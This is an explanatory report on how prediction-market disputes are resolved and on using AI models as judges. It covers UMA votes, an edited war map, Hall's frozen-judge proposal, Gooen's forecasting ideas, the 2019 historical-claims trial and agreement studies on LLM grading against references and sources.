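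UMA's voters had already ruled against an earlier outfit, when most news organisations avoided the word. That precedent favoured No, although much of the press coverage now supported Yes. No received 93.25% of the vote on 4 July. The market closed four days later after $242 million in trading, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*.

Yes shares, which would have paid a dollar, never traded above 20 cents in the final period, so most of the money was on No. Some accounts still describe the No resolution as a reversal, because someone had first proposed Yes. The figures are consistent with voters following precedent or protecting their own bets. Outsiders can't tell which, because the voters are anonymous and may trade in the markets they decide.

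A definition of "suit" would have helped, though perhaps less than expected. For a market on Venezuela, Polymarket's definition of "invasion" covered only an offensive whose aim was to take control of some part of the country. In January 2026 US forces captured Maduro, and the United States announced that it would run the country. Under that definition, whether this was an invasion depended on what the United States intended. Polymarket resolved the market No, and traders who had bet on Yes objected.

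### The map of Ukraine: a source that someone can edit

Many Polymarket contracts on the war in Ukraine rely on an online map from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington. By mid-November 2025, the site had nearly 100 active markets on the war, with almost $100 million at stake, according to Meduza (2025). On 15 November, the map briefly showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad that had not happened. A market on whether Russia would capture the town resolved Yes, and the advance then disappeared from the map, as 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* first reported. Traders had put $1.3 million into the market, and the longest-odds bets made profits of up to 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*.

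In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the institute confirms that someone made an unauthorised edit to the map. It dates the edit to the night of 15 to 16 November, Eastern time, but 404 Media gives the time as 10:48 UTC on the 15th, which was early that morning in Washington. An unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had dismissed a staff member. The statement gave no motive, so the public evidence that somebody edited the map to win a bet is mostly the timing. Polymarket did not reverse the payouts, according to ISHR, a human rights organisation.

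An AI resolver that followed the contract would have made the same mistake. CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk* reports that several contracts listed a second map, but only as a backup in case the institute's map became unavailable. That backup didn't cover a map that was available but false. A resolver with permission to compare maps might have noticed the discrepancy, but it could also have overruled a correct source that traders had relied on. A narrower remedy is for contracts to require the final version of the institute's map, which is now possible because the institute has begun labelling the map as provisional while edits are under way and as final afterwards.

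### The shutdown page: a source that lags the event

Traders bet on the date the 2025 US government shutdown would end, and a dispute followed even though nobody had tampered with the source. The contract defined the end date as the day the Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel agency, announced that the government was no longer shut down. The rules that Struct reproduces for one such market even covered partial shutdowns and holiday closures.

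President Trump signed the funding bill on the evening of 12 November, and the agency updated its page on the 13th. Squiffs and Capozzalo (2025), in *End of Gov't Shutdown Brings More Polymarket Drama*, report that the price of the 12 November outcome fell from a peak of 97% to 72% by 11 pm and to 1% after midnight. Some traders kept buying while the agency's page still showed the government as closed. Polymarket had told them to read the rules in a large banner on the market.

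The outcome was correct under those rules, and any competent resolver would have reached it. The problem was a criterion that could differ from the event by a day, which a judge can't fix afterwards without rewriting the contract. Kalshi had a similar problem with a market on the size of the audience for the 2025 Oscars. It resolved the market on the first figure the New York Times published and kept that result when the newspaper gave a higher figure the next day.

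### Language models and the final votes

In Wen and colleagues' test on 259 disputed markets, DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's final ruling on 232, Alibaba's Qwen Max on 231 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 228. These results are too close to rank the models. Qwen Max was the most consistent, giving the same answer in all three runs on 96% of markets, compared with 88% for DeepSeek.

Claude, the best of four models at predicting disputes from the rules alone, caught only 34% of the markets that users later disputed, and 63% of its warnings were right. GPT-4o was right 40% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The researchers' conclusion that faults in the wording matter little goes too far, because the models may have missed the faults. The Venezuelan rules, for example, contained a conflict that a careful reader could have found before the election.

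The final ruling is also a questionable ground truth. A model that answered No on whether Zelensky wore a suit counts as right in this test, even if he did wear one. If the voters were wrong in 5% of these yes-or-no disputes, a model that matched 89.6% of their rulings could have been right on anywhere from 84.6% of the markets, if it repeated all of the voters' mistakes, to 94.6%, if it repeated none. Examining the 27 markets on which DeepSeek and the voters differed might have narrowed this range, but Wen and colleagues did not do so. They also don't report how many of the 259 markets ended in No, so readers can't correct the agreement for chance.

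The models could use only evidence from before each ruling, but that could include market prices and traders' arguments. A model that found these could have predicted the vote without judging the event. The study is good evidence that models can usually reproduce token holders' decisions with far less effort, but it doesn't show that the models' decisions are better.

### Hall's proposal to fix the judge in advance

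In January 2026 Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposed replacing such votes with an AI judge that traders can inspect before they bet. a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* sets out the plan and uses the same four disputes to argue for it. Hall asks four things of a resolution mechanism:

- It should resist manipulation, including bribery and planted news.
- It should be reasonably accurate, with no systematic errors.
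- Traders should know exactly how it will work before they bet.
- Traders should be able to believe that it favours nobody.

The creator of a market would choose a dated version of a language model, write the exact prompt and list the sources the model may consult. A blockchain would record these choices so that nobody could change them. When the market ended, the model would run with that prompt, and its answer would determine who got paid. Hall suggests starting with low-stakes contracts and leaving people to decide which models to trust and what to do about obvious errors.

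The publisher's parent, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is an investor in the prediction market Kalshi. The essay's disclaimer links to a list of the firm's investments but doesn't name any. Hall's biography mentions advisory work for startups and blockchain protocols.

The proposal's clearest advantage is that it would have removed the anonymous voters from the suit market. Traders could also have tested the Venezuelan rules by asking the chosen model what it would do if the electoral commission and the press disagreed. But the model would have read the same edited map and late web page as a human judge. Hall recognises that attackers could plant stories in the listed sources and recommends using several independent ones. With the model and prompt public, an attacker could also test drafts of a false story until one changed the verdict.

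### Is a predictable judge enough?

Hall accepts that models make mistakes but argues that a judge only has to be predictable, because traders can allow for its known habits. This is partly right. Suppose an event has probability p, and the judge says Yes with probability s if it happens and f if it doesn't. A fair price for a Yes share is then

price = ps + (1 − p)f

If s is 0.90, f is 0.05 and the event has a 60% chance, the share is worth 56 cents. That price is fair to anyone who knows the judge's error rates, and a reader who knows them can calculate the 60% chance from the price.

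But error rates are hardest to know for unusual cases. If s could be anything from 0.70 to 0.95, the same price of 56 cents fits a probability anywhere from 57% to 78%. Traders might still be content, but other people would learn much less about the world from the price. Hall makes this complaint about bad resolution, writing that it turns prices into "a murky mix" of the real probability and beliefs about the ruling. A forecasting benchmark that relied on such verdicts would also be less informative.

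Two markets that Hall lists as failures also count against the claim. Anyone who read the shutdown contract could predict how it would resolve, and traders in the suit market had priced in its result.

### Getting the same answer twice

The same model may give different answers to the same prompt. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that a losing trader could repeat the run and get the opposite verdict, which would leave no official answer to audit.

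The variation comes from the way graphics processors do arithmetic. They perform thousands of calculations at once, and the order in which these finish can change. Because computers round their results, the order affects the sum. If a machine keeps four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. Differences like this can change one word of a model's output, and everything after it may then change too.

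The response Bankless describes is EigenAI, a system for running models. Everyone who runs or checks a model must use the same type of processor, with mathematical software that does calculations in a fixed order. EigenAI reported identical outputs in all 10,000 of its test runs, with little loss of speed. Its operators publish a result, which stands unless someone challenges it. If someone does, independent verifiers rerun the model on secure hardware, and the operator loses money if the outputs differ. EigenAI's developer, Eigen Labs, is another Andreessen Horowitz investment.

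This answers the narrow objection well, but it guarantees the same output only for the same input. A resolver that searches the web may find different pages the next day, so the system would have to store every page the model read the first time. The approach also requires control over the model, so it doesn't suit one that a company offers only through its own servers and may later withdraw.

A judge that gives the same answer on every run also has a drawback, because disagreement between runs can flag a doubtful case for a person to examine. DeepSeek's three runs disagreed on 32 of the 259 disputed markets.

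### AI resolution in use

Few platforms have let AI models decide who gets paid. Prophet, a small prediction market, ran a limited trial with $10,000 for trading, due to end on 8 May 2026. TodayOnChain reports that several language models settled its contracts and that users bet against an AI instead of each other. Prophet therefore supplied both the judge and the opposing trader, which weakens Hall's argument that an AI judge has no stake in the outcome.

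According to Blockworks, XO Market planned an "AI-first" system that would resolve ordinary contracts automatically and send disputes to randomly chosen token holders. Jurors who voted with the minority would lose tokens, so the hardest cases would still depend on an incentive much like UMA's. *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Polymarket was testing new contracts with interchangeable resolution systems, which might eventually allow an AI judge. No dispute over an AI verdict is yet as well known as the one over Zelensky's suit, but a trial with $10,000 at stake gave people little reason to dispute a verdict.

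## Proposals and small trials for judging beyond forecasting

Hall proposed AI judges for contracts about public events. Ozzie Gooen, who runs QURI, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, had earlier suggested using them for questions with no clear outcome. *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting* (Gooen, 2024) gives the example "Will project X generally be considered a failure in 2026?" A forecasting site would normally need a human expert to settle this, and experts have quirks that forecasters find hard to predict. Gooen would instead ask forecasters whether a particular AI system, averaged over 20 runs, will call the project a failure.

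The system would be a language model and its surrounding software, packaged under a version number so that anyone could run exactly the same system. Forecasters could give it invented news from 2026 and see how it resolved the question, so they should rarely be surprised by the real verdict. Gooen also suggests having such systems independently resolve every question on Metaculus and similar sites to identify resolvers with unusually high error rates. Gooen published an early exploration of AI for resolving forecasting questions in January 2025, a year before Bosse and colleagues reported on their resolver.

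### The argument for wider use

Gooen's notes contain the parts of a general argument for AI judges, though they don't set it out in this form:

1. A resolver is a general research procedure. It reads a question, looks for evidence and applies criteria, whatever the subject.
2. People can freeze this procedure, rerun it and inspect it.
3. The procedure is cheap.
4. It can therefore judge any claim for which someone can write criteria.

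Searching carries over to other subjects, since an agent can look for eighteenth-century wage data with the same tools it uses to look for a sanctions notice. More research also helps when facts are missing. FutureSearch split forecasting questions into three to five subquestions, researched each one and used the results in the final forecast, which improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132.

The ability to apply criteria carries over less well from forecasting questions to other kinds of work. Bosse and colleagues could tell their resolver to read the criteria literally, but reading "generally considered a failure" literally helps very little. The judge has to supply its own standard of failure, and accuracy on forecasting questions doesn't measure how well it does that.

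### Freezing and rerunning a judge

Gooen lists several ways a model is easier to study than a person. Researchers can run it 500 times in parallel, change one part while leaving the rest alone, or limit it to documents from before a certain date. Gooen acknowledges that the surrounding software is harder to control. It changes often, developers may be unable to restore an old version, and every team builds it differently. To address this, Gooen suggests a simple web service that offers several unchanging versions and that people trust to stay online.

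A frozen judge can still give different verdicts on the same work. Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, used AI judges to assess a chatbot for students, checking, for instance, whether it stayed on topic and avoided giving answers away. *Smoothing Out LLM Variance* reports that repeating the same evaluation gave different results with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Developers can reduce this variation by making the model choose its most probable output each time. But Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, warn that this doesn't guarantee reliability, because a single sample can still be misleading. For example, if a model gives "failure" a 55% probability, it will answer "failure" every time under this setting, which hides how close the decision was.

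Gooen's 20 runs would show the split, but they wouldn't always settle it. If each run independently returns "failure" with probability 60%, 20 runs have about a 13% chance of producing a majority for the opposite verdict and a 12% chance of a tie. If the probability is 90%, the majority will almost never change, so averaging works best on cases that were already fairly clear.

The wording of the prompt matters too. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on prompts reworded without changing their meaning. Even GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the best at the time, were substantially sensitive to the wording. Newer models may be less so. Keeping the prompt fixed makes the verdict repeatable, but the verdict is still arbitrary if an equally good wording would have produced a different one.

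### What a verdict costs

Astral Codex Ten describes a forecast from FutureSearch's system that took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. At that price, Gooen's 20 runs would cost $160 per claim. That is little for a decision about a large grant, but judging a thousand claims would cost $160,000.

Running the judge is also only part of the expense. Someone has to write usable criteria and check the judge's verdicts to learn its error rate. Subjective questions probably need more of both, because their criteria are harder to write and the people checking verdicts disagree more.

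### Can criteria make any claim judgeable?

Clear criteria often replace the question people care about with one that is easier to answer. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on principles for resolving forecasts, compares speed limits with a ban on "unsafe" driving. A camera can enforce a speed limit because it only has to check one number. But the essay adds that explicit rules are fragile. For example, a driver can obey the limit on an icy road and still be dangerous.

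Gooen's project question avoids this problem by making the judge's opinion the criterion. Any question can be decided this way, including whether an essay is good, because the answer is whatever the judge says. But because the verdict is correct by definition, it can't be evidence that the judge recognises failed projects or good essays. The premises support the claim that an AI judge can give an affordable and fairly repeatable verdict on almost anything, but researchers still have to test whether its verdicts are valid for each kind of work.

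### The 2019 trial on historical claims

Gooen had already helped run a small trial of a related idea, in which people did both the forecasting and the judging. According to *Amplifying Generalist Research via Forecasting* (2019), the trial aimed to extend the judgment of one trusted researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, to more claims than she had time to check. Van Nostrand is known for a series of blog posts that test the claims in books.

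Van Nostrand picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe did. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate of how likely it was to be true, as a probability distribution. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. They didn't know which claims she would examine, and they earned more the further they improved on the group's combined forecast.

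She then spent six hours examining eight of the ten claims, chosen at random. She could read the forecasters' sources and models, but the organisers had removed their probabilities and general opinions. She didn't change any verdicts when she later saw the forecasts. She also researched two of the claims for another three hours each, and re-evaluated the other six from her notes a week later. The organisers found her highly consistent, although working from her own notes made this an easy test of consistency.

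The main group had 19 forecasters, recruited mostly through effective altruism and forecasting circles, and the average of their forecasts predicted Van Nostrand's verdicts well. The organisers used a logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect score is 0. The group averaged −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70% to a yes-or-no event that then happens (log₂ 0.7 = −0.51). Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, which corresponds to giving the event 6%. These conversions are approximate because the forecasts were distributions.

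A second group, recruited from a website for paid online tasks, also scored about −4. These forecasters put in less effort, and the organisers hadn't told them whose conclusions they were predicting. Some of the first group's advantage may therefore have come from knowing Van Nostrand rather than history. Forecasters in two earlier trials, which involved about a tenth of the forecasting effort, had also predicted her verdicts poorly. One success on eight claims shows that the method can work, but is too little evidence to estimate how often it will.

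The method didn't save money either. Counting the value of everyone's time but not the organisers' own work, a combined forecast from the 19 people cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand and reduced uncertainty roughly 86% as much as her research did, or about 72% as much per dollar. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim, which suggests that a smaller group could have been better value. The calculation assumes that Van Nostrand's verdicts were unbiased, so it measures how well the forecasters predicted her verdicts, not how much anyone learned about the industrial revolution.

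### Judging a random sample

Random selection lets one judge cover many claims because forecasters can't tell which ones will count. Suppose the judge checks each claim with probability q, and a good forecast on it would earn a reward R if the judge checked everything. If the organisers pay R/q on the claims that the judge checks and nothing on the rest, the expected reward is still

q × (R/q) = R

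If a judge has time to check only 20 of 1,000 claims, or 2%, the rewards on those claims must be 50 times as large as they would be if every claim were checked. At 45 minutes per claim, the judge works for 15 hours instead of 750. The expected payment to forecasters stays the same, because they still have to study all 1,000 claims. The 2019 trial checked 80% of its claims, so it barely tested how much of the judge's time this method can save.

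A reader of *Amplifying Generalist Research via Forecasting* argued that it would be simpler to hire ten people, read their research and pay them according to its quality. Evaluating research is usually easier than doing it, and an employer can reward things that a forecast leaves out, such as a clear explanation. The reader also pointed out that forecasters gain from private information, such as knowing about a decisive document, only if the judge is likely to find it too.

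An AI judge makes it affordable to examine every claim, since a single $8 run on each of the 1,000 claims would cost $8,000. Forecasters would add little on a historical claim, because anyone could run the judge and read the verdict. They would still be useful for questions about the future, where the evidence the judge needs doesn't exist yet.

The researcher's time is then better spent checking a random sample of the AI judge's verdicts, as people did for the resolver that Bosse and colleagues built. The AI judge takes the forecasters' place, but it won't try harder just because someone may check its work, so the sample only measures its errors. The choice of claims has to stay secret until the judge has finished, or its developers could tune it to the claims that the researcher will check.

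### Predicting the judge instead of the truth

The forecasters in the 2019 trial earned money for matching Van Nostrand's judgments, whether or not she was right about history. Suppose a forecaster thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true but sees only a 30% chance that the judge will accept the claim, because she will probably distrust the evidence. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Forecasting 80% has an expected score of 0.21 + (0.8 − 0.3)² = 0.46, so a forecaster who knows more than the judge is penalized for reporting their real belief.

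Readers raised two more problems with the trial. Van Nostrand and forecasters from similar circles might share a bias, such as one against conventional wisdom, which would make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. Also, nobody could earn anything by pointing out such a bias. One of the organisers replied that they expected the method to get closer to the truth than most alternatives, but still be several steps away.

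A frozen AI judge makes the problem worse, since people can rehearse with it as often as they like. Gooen, like Hall, treats the judge's predictability as an advantage. It helps forecasters who want to know how the judge will score them, but not a funder who wants to know whether a project failed.

The organisers of the 2019 trial suggested asking forecasters what they believe as well as what they expect the judge to say. Someone who predicts the judge well but disagrees may know something the judge doesn't, so asking would help find mistakes. A reader noted that such a person may simply be biased, perhaps out of loyalty to a group. The scoring also wouldn't reward forecasters for reporting their own beliefs honestly. The organisers also considered using several judges, or scoring judges on how well they predict what they will say after more research.

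Another reply is to leave the verdict to a better judge in the future, such as an AI model that doesn't exist yet. Forecasters can't practice on that model, so their best strategy is closer to working out what is true. But they have to predict the conclusions of something that may be smarter than they are, and they might wait years to be paid. They also can't inspect the model in advance, which is the main attraction of a frozen judge.

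Freezing the judge also has a drawback, as Gooen recognises. A model's forecasts are likely to get worse as events move further from its training date, even if it can search the web. An old model used as a judge may have similar trouble with new institutions and terms. Organisers could compromise by using a frozen judge for most questions and a later model for a random few, so that forecasters have some reason to consider more than the frozen judge's tendencies.

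### Opinion fuzzing

A third reply is to make the verdict depend on many judges and prompts. *Opinion Fuzzing* (2025) proposes asking several models the same question in 4 to 20 wordings and from the viewpoint of different personas, such as a domain expert or a sceptic. The user studies the spread of answers instead of only taking the average. In the essay's invented example, a single model gives a 65% chance that US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. A wider sample shows that asking whether this is "achievable" raises the estimate by about 12 percentage points.

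The essay proposes the method to reduce variance, but the method should also make a judge harder to game, because a phrase would have to sway most of the combinations of model and prompt instead of just one. It would not correct mistakes that all the models share. The essay warns that similar training makes such mistakes likely, and that the answers may cluster tightly around a wrong one.

The essay illustrates the risk with a small demonstration in which several models said whether they agreed that there was at least a 10% chance that the US would no longer count as a democracy in The Economist's index by 2030. Showing them a particular article changed many of the models' opinions, while critical comments on the article seemed to have little effect. The article may have deserved this influence, but an article written to mislead might have been just as persuasive.

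The evidence that repeated sampling improves accuracy comes from forecasting. The winner of a Metaculus contest for bots in late 2024 combined three runs of GPT-4o with five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped the two most extreme forecasts and averaged the other six. In the same contest, 76% of prize winners took the average or median of repeated calls. Averaging probabilities is useful when later events can show which errors cancelled out. It is less clear what averaging the scores of an expert persona and a sceptic persona would show about the quality of a piece of writing, and the essay says that personas need testing before anyone relies on them.

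At the prices it lists, 400 short calls, each with about 500 words of input and 200 of output, cost between $0.11 with DeepSeek V3.2 and $3.80 with Claude Opus 4.5. At $8 each, 400 research runs would cost $3,200. A user could save money by gathering the evidence once and varying only the judging, but then every answer would depend on the same search.

### Features that make forecasting questions easy to judge

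Much of a resolver's success depends on how forecasting questions are built. Five features help:

- The criteria are fixed in advance, so nobody can adjust them to suit the result.
- The question concerns a dated event, which tells the judge what to look for and when to stop.
- A public record lets a second person check the same evidence.
- There are only a few possible verdicts, so disagreements are easy to spot and count.
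- The judge can annul a question instead of guessing.

Other kinds of work have some of these features, as three examples show:

| Feature | Historical claim | A grant's value | An essay's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed in advance | Possible if the terms are measurable | Possible for milestones | Possible as a rubric, though readers will apply it differently |
| Dated event | Sometimes, but many claims concern long trends | For milestones only | None |
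| Public record | Often incomplete or contradictory | Partial | The essay itself |
| Few possible verdicts | Supported, contradicted or undecided | No natural set | Usually a scale |
| Option to annul | Useful when the evidence is lost | Useful for individual milestones | Rarely useful |

Historical claims come closest to forecasting questions, but some are much harder to judge than others. The 2019 trial also included a question about the average French wage before the industrial revolution, as a percentage of the average British wage. A judge can look for figures once someone has specified the years, the workers and whether to adjust for prices. The claim about Britain's legal climate is harder. One forecaster argued that the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had curbed arbitrary power and strengthened the merchants. Even if this is correct, the judge has to weigh it against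 conditions in several other countries. An AI judge would be more reliable on narrower claims about particular laws.

A funder can turn part of a grant's value into forecasting questions, such as whether the recipient will publish a dataset by a certain date. But the value also depends on what would have happened without the money, which no record contains. A judge of grants could also agree with experts almost every time and still overlook the grant that matters most. *Amplifying Generalist Research via Forecasting* gives a similar example, in which forecasters always predict that a venture capitalist will reject a startup. They are right 99 times out of 100, but the one investment they miss earns far more than everything else.

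Judging an essay's quality is least like resolving a forecasting question. The judge already has the full text, so better searching may help it check the essay's facts but won't settle whether the argument is interesting or well made. Writers can also change what is being judged, which isn't possible when the question is about, say, eighteenth-century wages. A writer with access to a frozen judge can revise an essay until its score rises, whether or not people would find the new version better. A funder or editor who used such a judge would need people to read a random sample of the highest-scoring essays, since those are most likely to have exploited the judge's biases.

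## Agreement studies on factual claims and answers

Marking a factual answer is much closer to resolving a forecast than marking an essay is. The task is easiest when the judge is given the correct answer and only has to decide whether a response matches it. It is harder when the judge must supply the answer itself or search for evidence, and harder still when experts disagree about what the evidence shows. Most of these studies use a person's verdict as the ground truth, so it matters how often people agree with each other.

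### Matching a response to a reference answer

Even matching an answer to a reference takes some understanding of language. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a question whose reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". A program that compares text letter by letter will reject "the FBI", but a language model will usually accept it.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how well models grade answers against a reference. They took multiple-choice questions, removed the options and had AI models answer in their own words. A second model compared each response with the reference answer. They instructed it to accept responses that were more specific than the reference, such as "Labrador" for "dog", and numbers that were off by less than 1%.

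One question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Google's Gemma 3 answered 2.89 joules per kelvin. The reference answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. A matcher only has to compare 2.89 with 0, while a judge without the reference has to account for the entropy of the surroundings, which Gemma's answer left out.

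For mathematics problems, a rule-based program supplied the ground truth. The researchers measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.98 when it compared responses with a reference answer, but only 0.72 when it judged the same responses without one. About half of the responses were correct, so these scores correspond to roughly 99% and 86% raw agreement. A Qwen3 model several hundred times smaller scored 0.97 with the reference answer. Ordinary multiple-choice marking scored 0.26, mostly because the model being tested often picked the right option for questions it couldn't answer without seeing the options.

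No program can mark answers written in ordinary prose, so two of the researchers graded about 800 responses on each of two harder tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. They kept only the questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single correct answer, which left 493 and 126 questions respectively. On these, the best matchers agreed with a human grader about as often as the two graders agreed with each other. Judges that weren't given the reference answer did clearly worse. More than 80% of the errors made by the strongest of these judges came from accepting wrong answers.

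The graders lacked the expertise to answer many of the questions and relied on the reference answers too. The study therefore shows that models can match answers as well as people can, but it doesn't show that the reference answers are true. The selection also removed many questions about law, psychology and history. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving a vague answer or listing several guesses.

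### Open-ended forecasting questions

The same group used answer matching to train and test forecasters on questions that have no fixed list of outcomes. One example question in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The question is resolved by an official announcement from parliament, and the answer is Yulia Svyrydenko.

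A model wrote each question from a news article that already contained the answer, so nobody had to resolve the question later. A second model rejected 60% of the drafts, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the question. The researchers also removed questions with numerical answers.

Two matching models agreed on about 97% of the forecasts, and a manual check found them at least 95% accurate. The accuracy figure covers only the matching, so even a perfect matcher would mark a correct forecast wrong if the article was wrong or the question-writing model misread it. The researchers left out long written forecasts because they saw no clear way to grade them.

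### Incomplete and false references

Judging answers against a reference is more often too strict than too lenient. In a test of 624 answers in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), this method made 66 errors that were too strict and 5 that were too lenient. Most of the strict errors occurred because the reference left out an acceptable answer. On 26 answers that the reference labels marked wrong but human annotators considered correct, judges with only the references gave average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges that had retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch often needs further checking.

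A judge may also ignore its reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told 13 models to grade against the reference they were given. They built the cases so that the right verdict was known, and people checked the results. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% after the swap. Across the judges, the most common failure was rejecting a response that matched the false reference. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with what the judge already believed.

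"Accuracy" in this experiment measures how often the judge follows the reference, even when the reference is false, so a judge that refuses to endorse a falsehood is not obviously worse. But the same habit would be a serious fault in a model that resolves forecasting questions, because it has to accept that a country appointed a new prime minister last week even if its training data names the old one.

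Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models don't solve the problem, but their figures suggest that newer ones may help. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 percentage points on any of the four datasets. On the science questions, a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the version that doesn't.

### Judging without a reference

A judge without a reference answer must rely on its own knowledge. Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, studied what happens when the judge lacks that knowledge. They collected 160 questions on business and finance with answers written by experts. They also corrected the reference answers, many of them wrong, to the two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues had used. Human experts then labelled 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. Some labels were judgment calls, because the annotators had to decide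 whether a response that left out part of the reference answer had omitted something crucial. In doubtful cases, they could lean towards "Correct" or choose "Unsure".

The researchers next split the questions by whether the judge had answered them correctly itself. They used two grading formats, and the table gives Cohen's kappa with the experts for the format in which agreement was generally higher:

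| Judge | Own answer to the question | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

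GPT-4o judged answers well only on questions it could answer itself. On the questions that each model had got wrong, the much smaller Qwen model with a human-written reference answer agreed with the experts far more than GPT-4o did without one. An average over all questions hides this weakness when the judge can answer most of them.

Zheng and colleagues' method gives a judge its own solution as the reference. In the table, this raised all three judges' agreement with the experts when the solution was right and lowered it when the solution was wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports the same pattern for a similar method.

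The human-written references helped partly because of the study's design. The experts graded against those references and were told to treat them as correct even if they spotted an error, so a judge with the same reference should agree with the experts more. But reference answers that GPT-4o wrote and people verified worked about as well, which suggests that a reference helps mainly because it is correct. Krumdick and colleagues therefore recommend that people at least check model-written references.

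False references made the judges reject correct answers. A slightly wrong reference could be worse than an irrelevant one or none at all. GPT-4o sometimes detected the error and still marked the correct response as correct, as when a reference swapped the definitions of an annuity and an American retirement account.

Today's models can answer many questions that GPT-4o could not, so they should less often have to judge answers to questions they can't answer themselves. They will still have to on the hardest questions, where people most want help.

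### Showing the judge the source

Sometimes no reference answer exists, but the judge can see the documents the work relied on. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an AI system that was asked what a second-storey extension usually costs. It found three relevant passages but replied that they didn't contain enough information. A judge that saw only this cautious reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

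The researchers tested three judges on claims that human annotators had labelled. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, so the cheapest judge with the source did far better than the best judge without it. In a related test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors it found with the full source.

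A reference answer is a poor substitute for the source when many different answers are acceptable. On news summaries, giving the judge the article raised its precision, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge presumably treated harmless differences between the reference and the summary it was grading as mistakes.

### Splitting and searching

A judge with neither a reference nor a source has to find its own evidence. *SAGE* (2025) traces the usual method to FActScore, a 2023 system that broke long answers into single facts and checked each against Wikipedia. SAFE, published in 2024, searched Google instead. According to *FactBench* (2024), SAFE splits an answer into facts, drops those irrelevant to the user's request, searches for evidence on the rest and labels each one supported or refuted.

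A checker needs a third label, "undecidable", for claims where the search finds no evidence either way, just as a resolver needs to be able to annul a question. With only two labels, the checker has to treat missing evidence as an answer, which caused resolvers trouble with events that never happened.

Splitting can change the verdict. Take the claim that SpaceX received a licence to launch Starship on 14 April 2023, called off an attempt on 17 April because of a frozen valve and launched the rocket the next day. The checker first separates the three parts. It has to rewrite the last one, because "the next day" means nothing by itself. It then searches for each part:

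| Part | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX received a licence to launch Starship on 14 April 2023 | The licence is dated 14 April | Supported |
| SpaceX called off an attempt on 17 April 2023 because of a frozen valve | News reports confirm the date and the cause | Supported |
| SpaceX launched Starship on 18 April 2023 | The rocket lifted off on 20 April | Refuted |

A judge that assesses a claim as a whole may find an article that covers only part of it and still mark the whole claim as supported. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists this as a recurring error.

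The checker must then combine the three verdicts. *CREDENCE* (2026) takes the majority label, which would make this false claim "supported" because two of its three parts are. FActScore reports the share of supported facts, here 67%, which is useful for grading a long answer but doesn't determine whether the claim is true. Since the parts are joined by "and", the sensible rule is to count the whole claim as refuted if any part is.

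That rule makes mistakes on individual parts matter more. If a checker judges each part correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will approve a true three-part claim only 73% of the time (0.9³) and a true ten-part claim only 35% of the time. Splitting a claim helps only if it makes the verdict on each part accurate enough to offset this.

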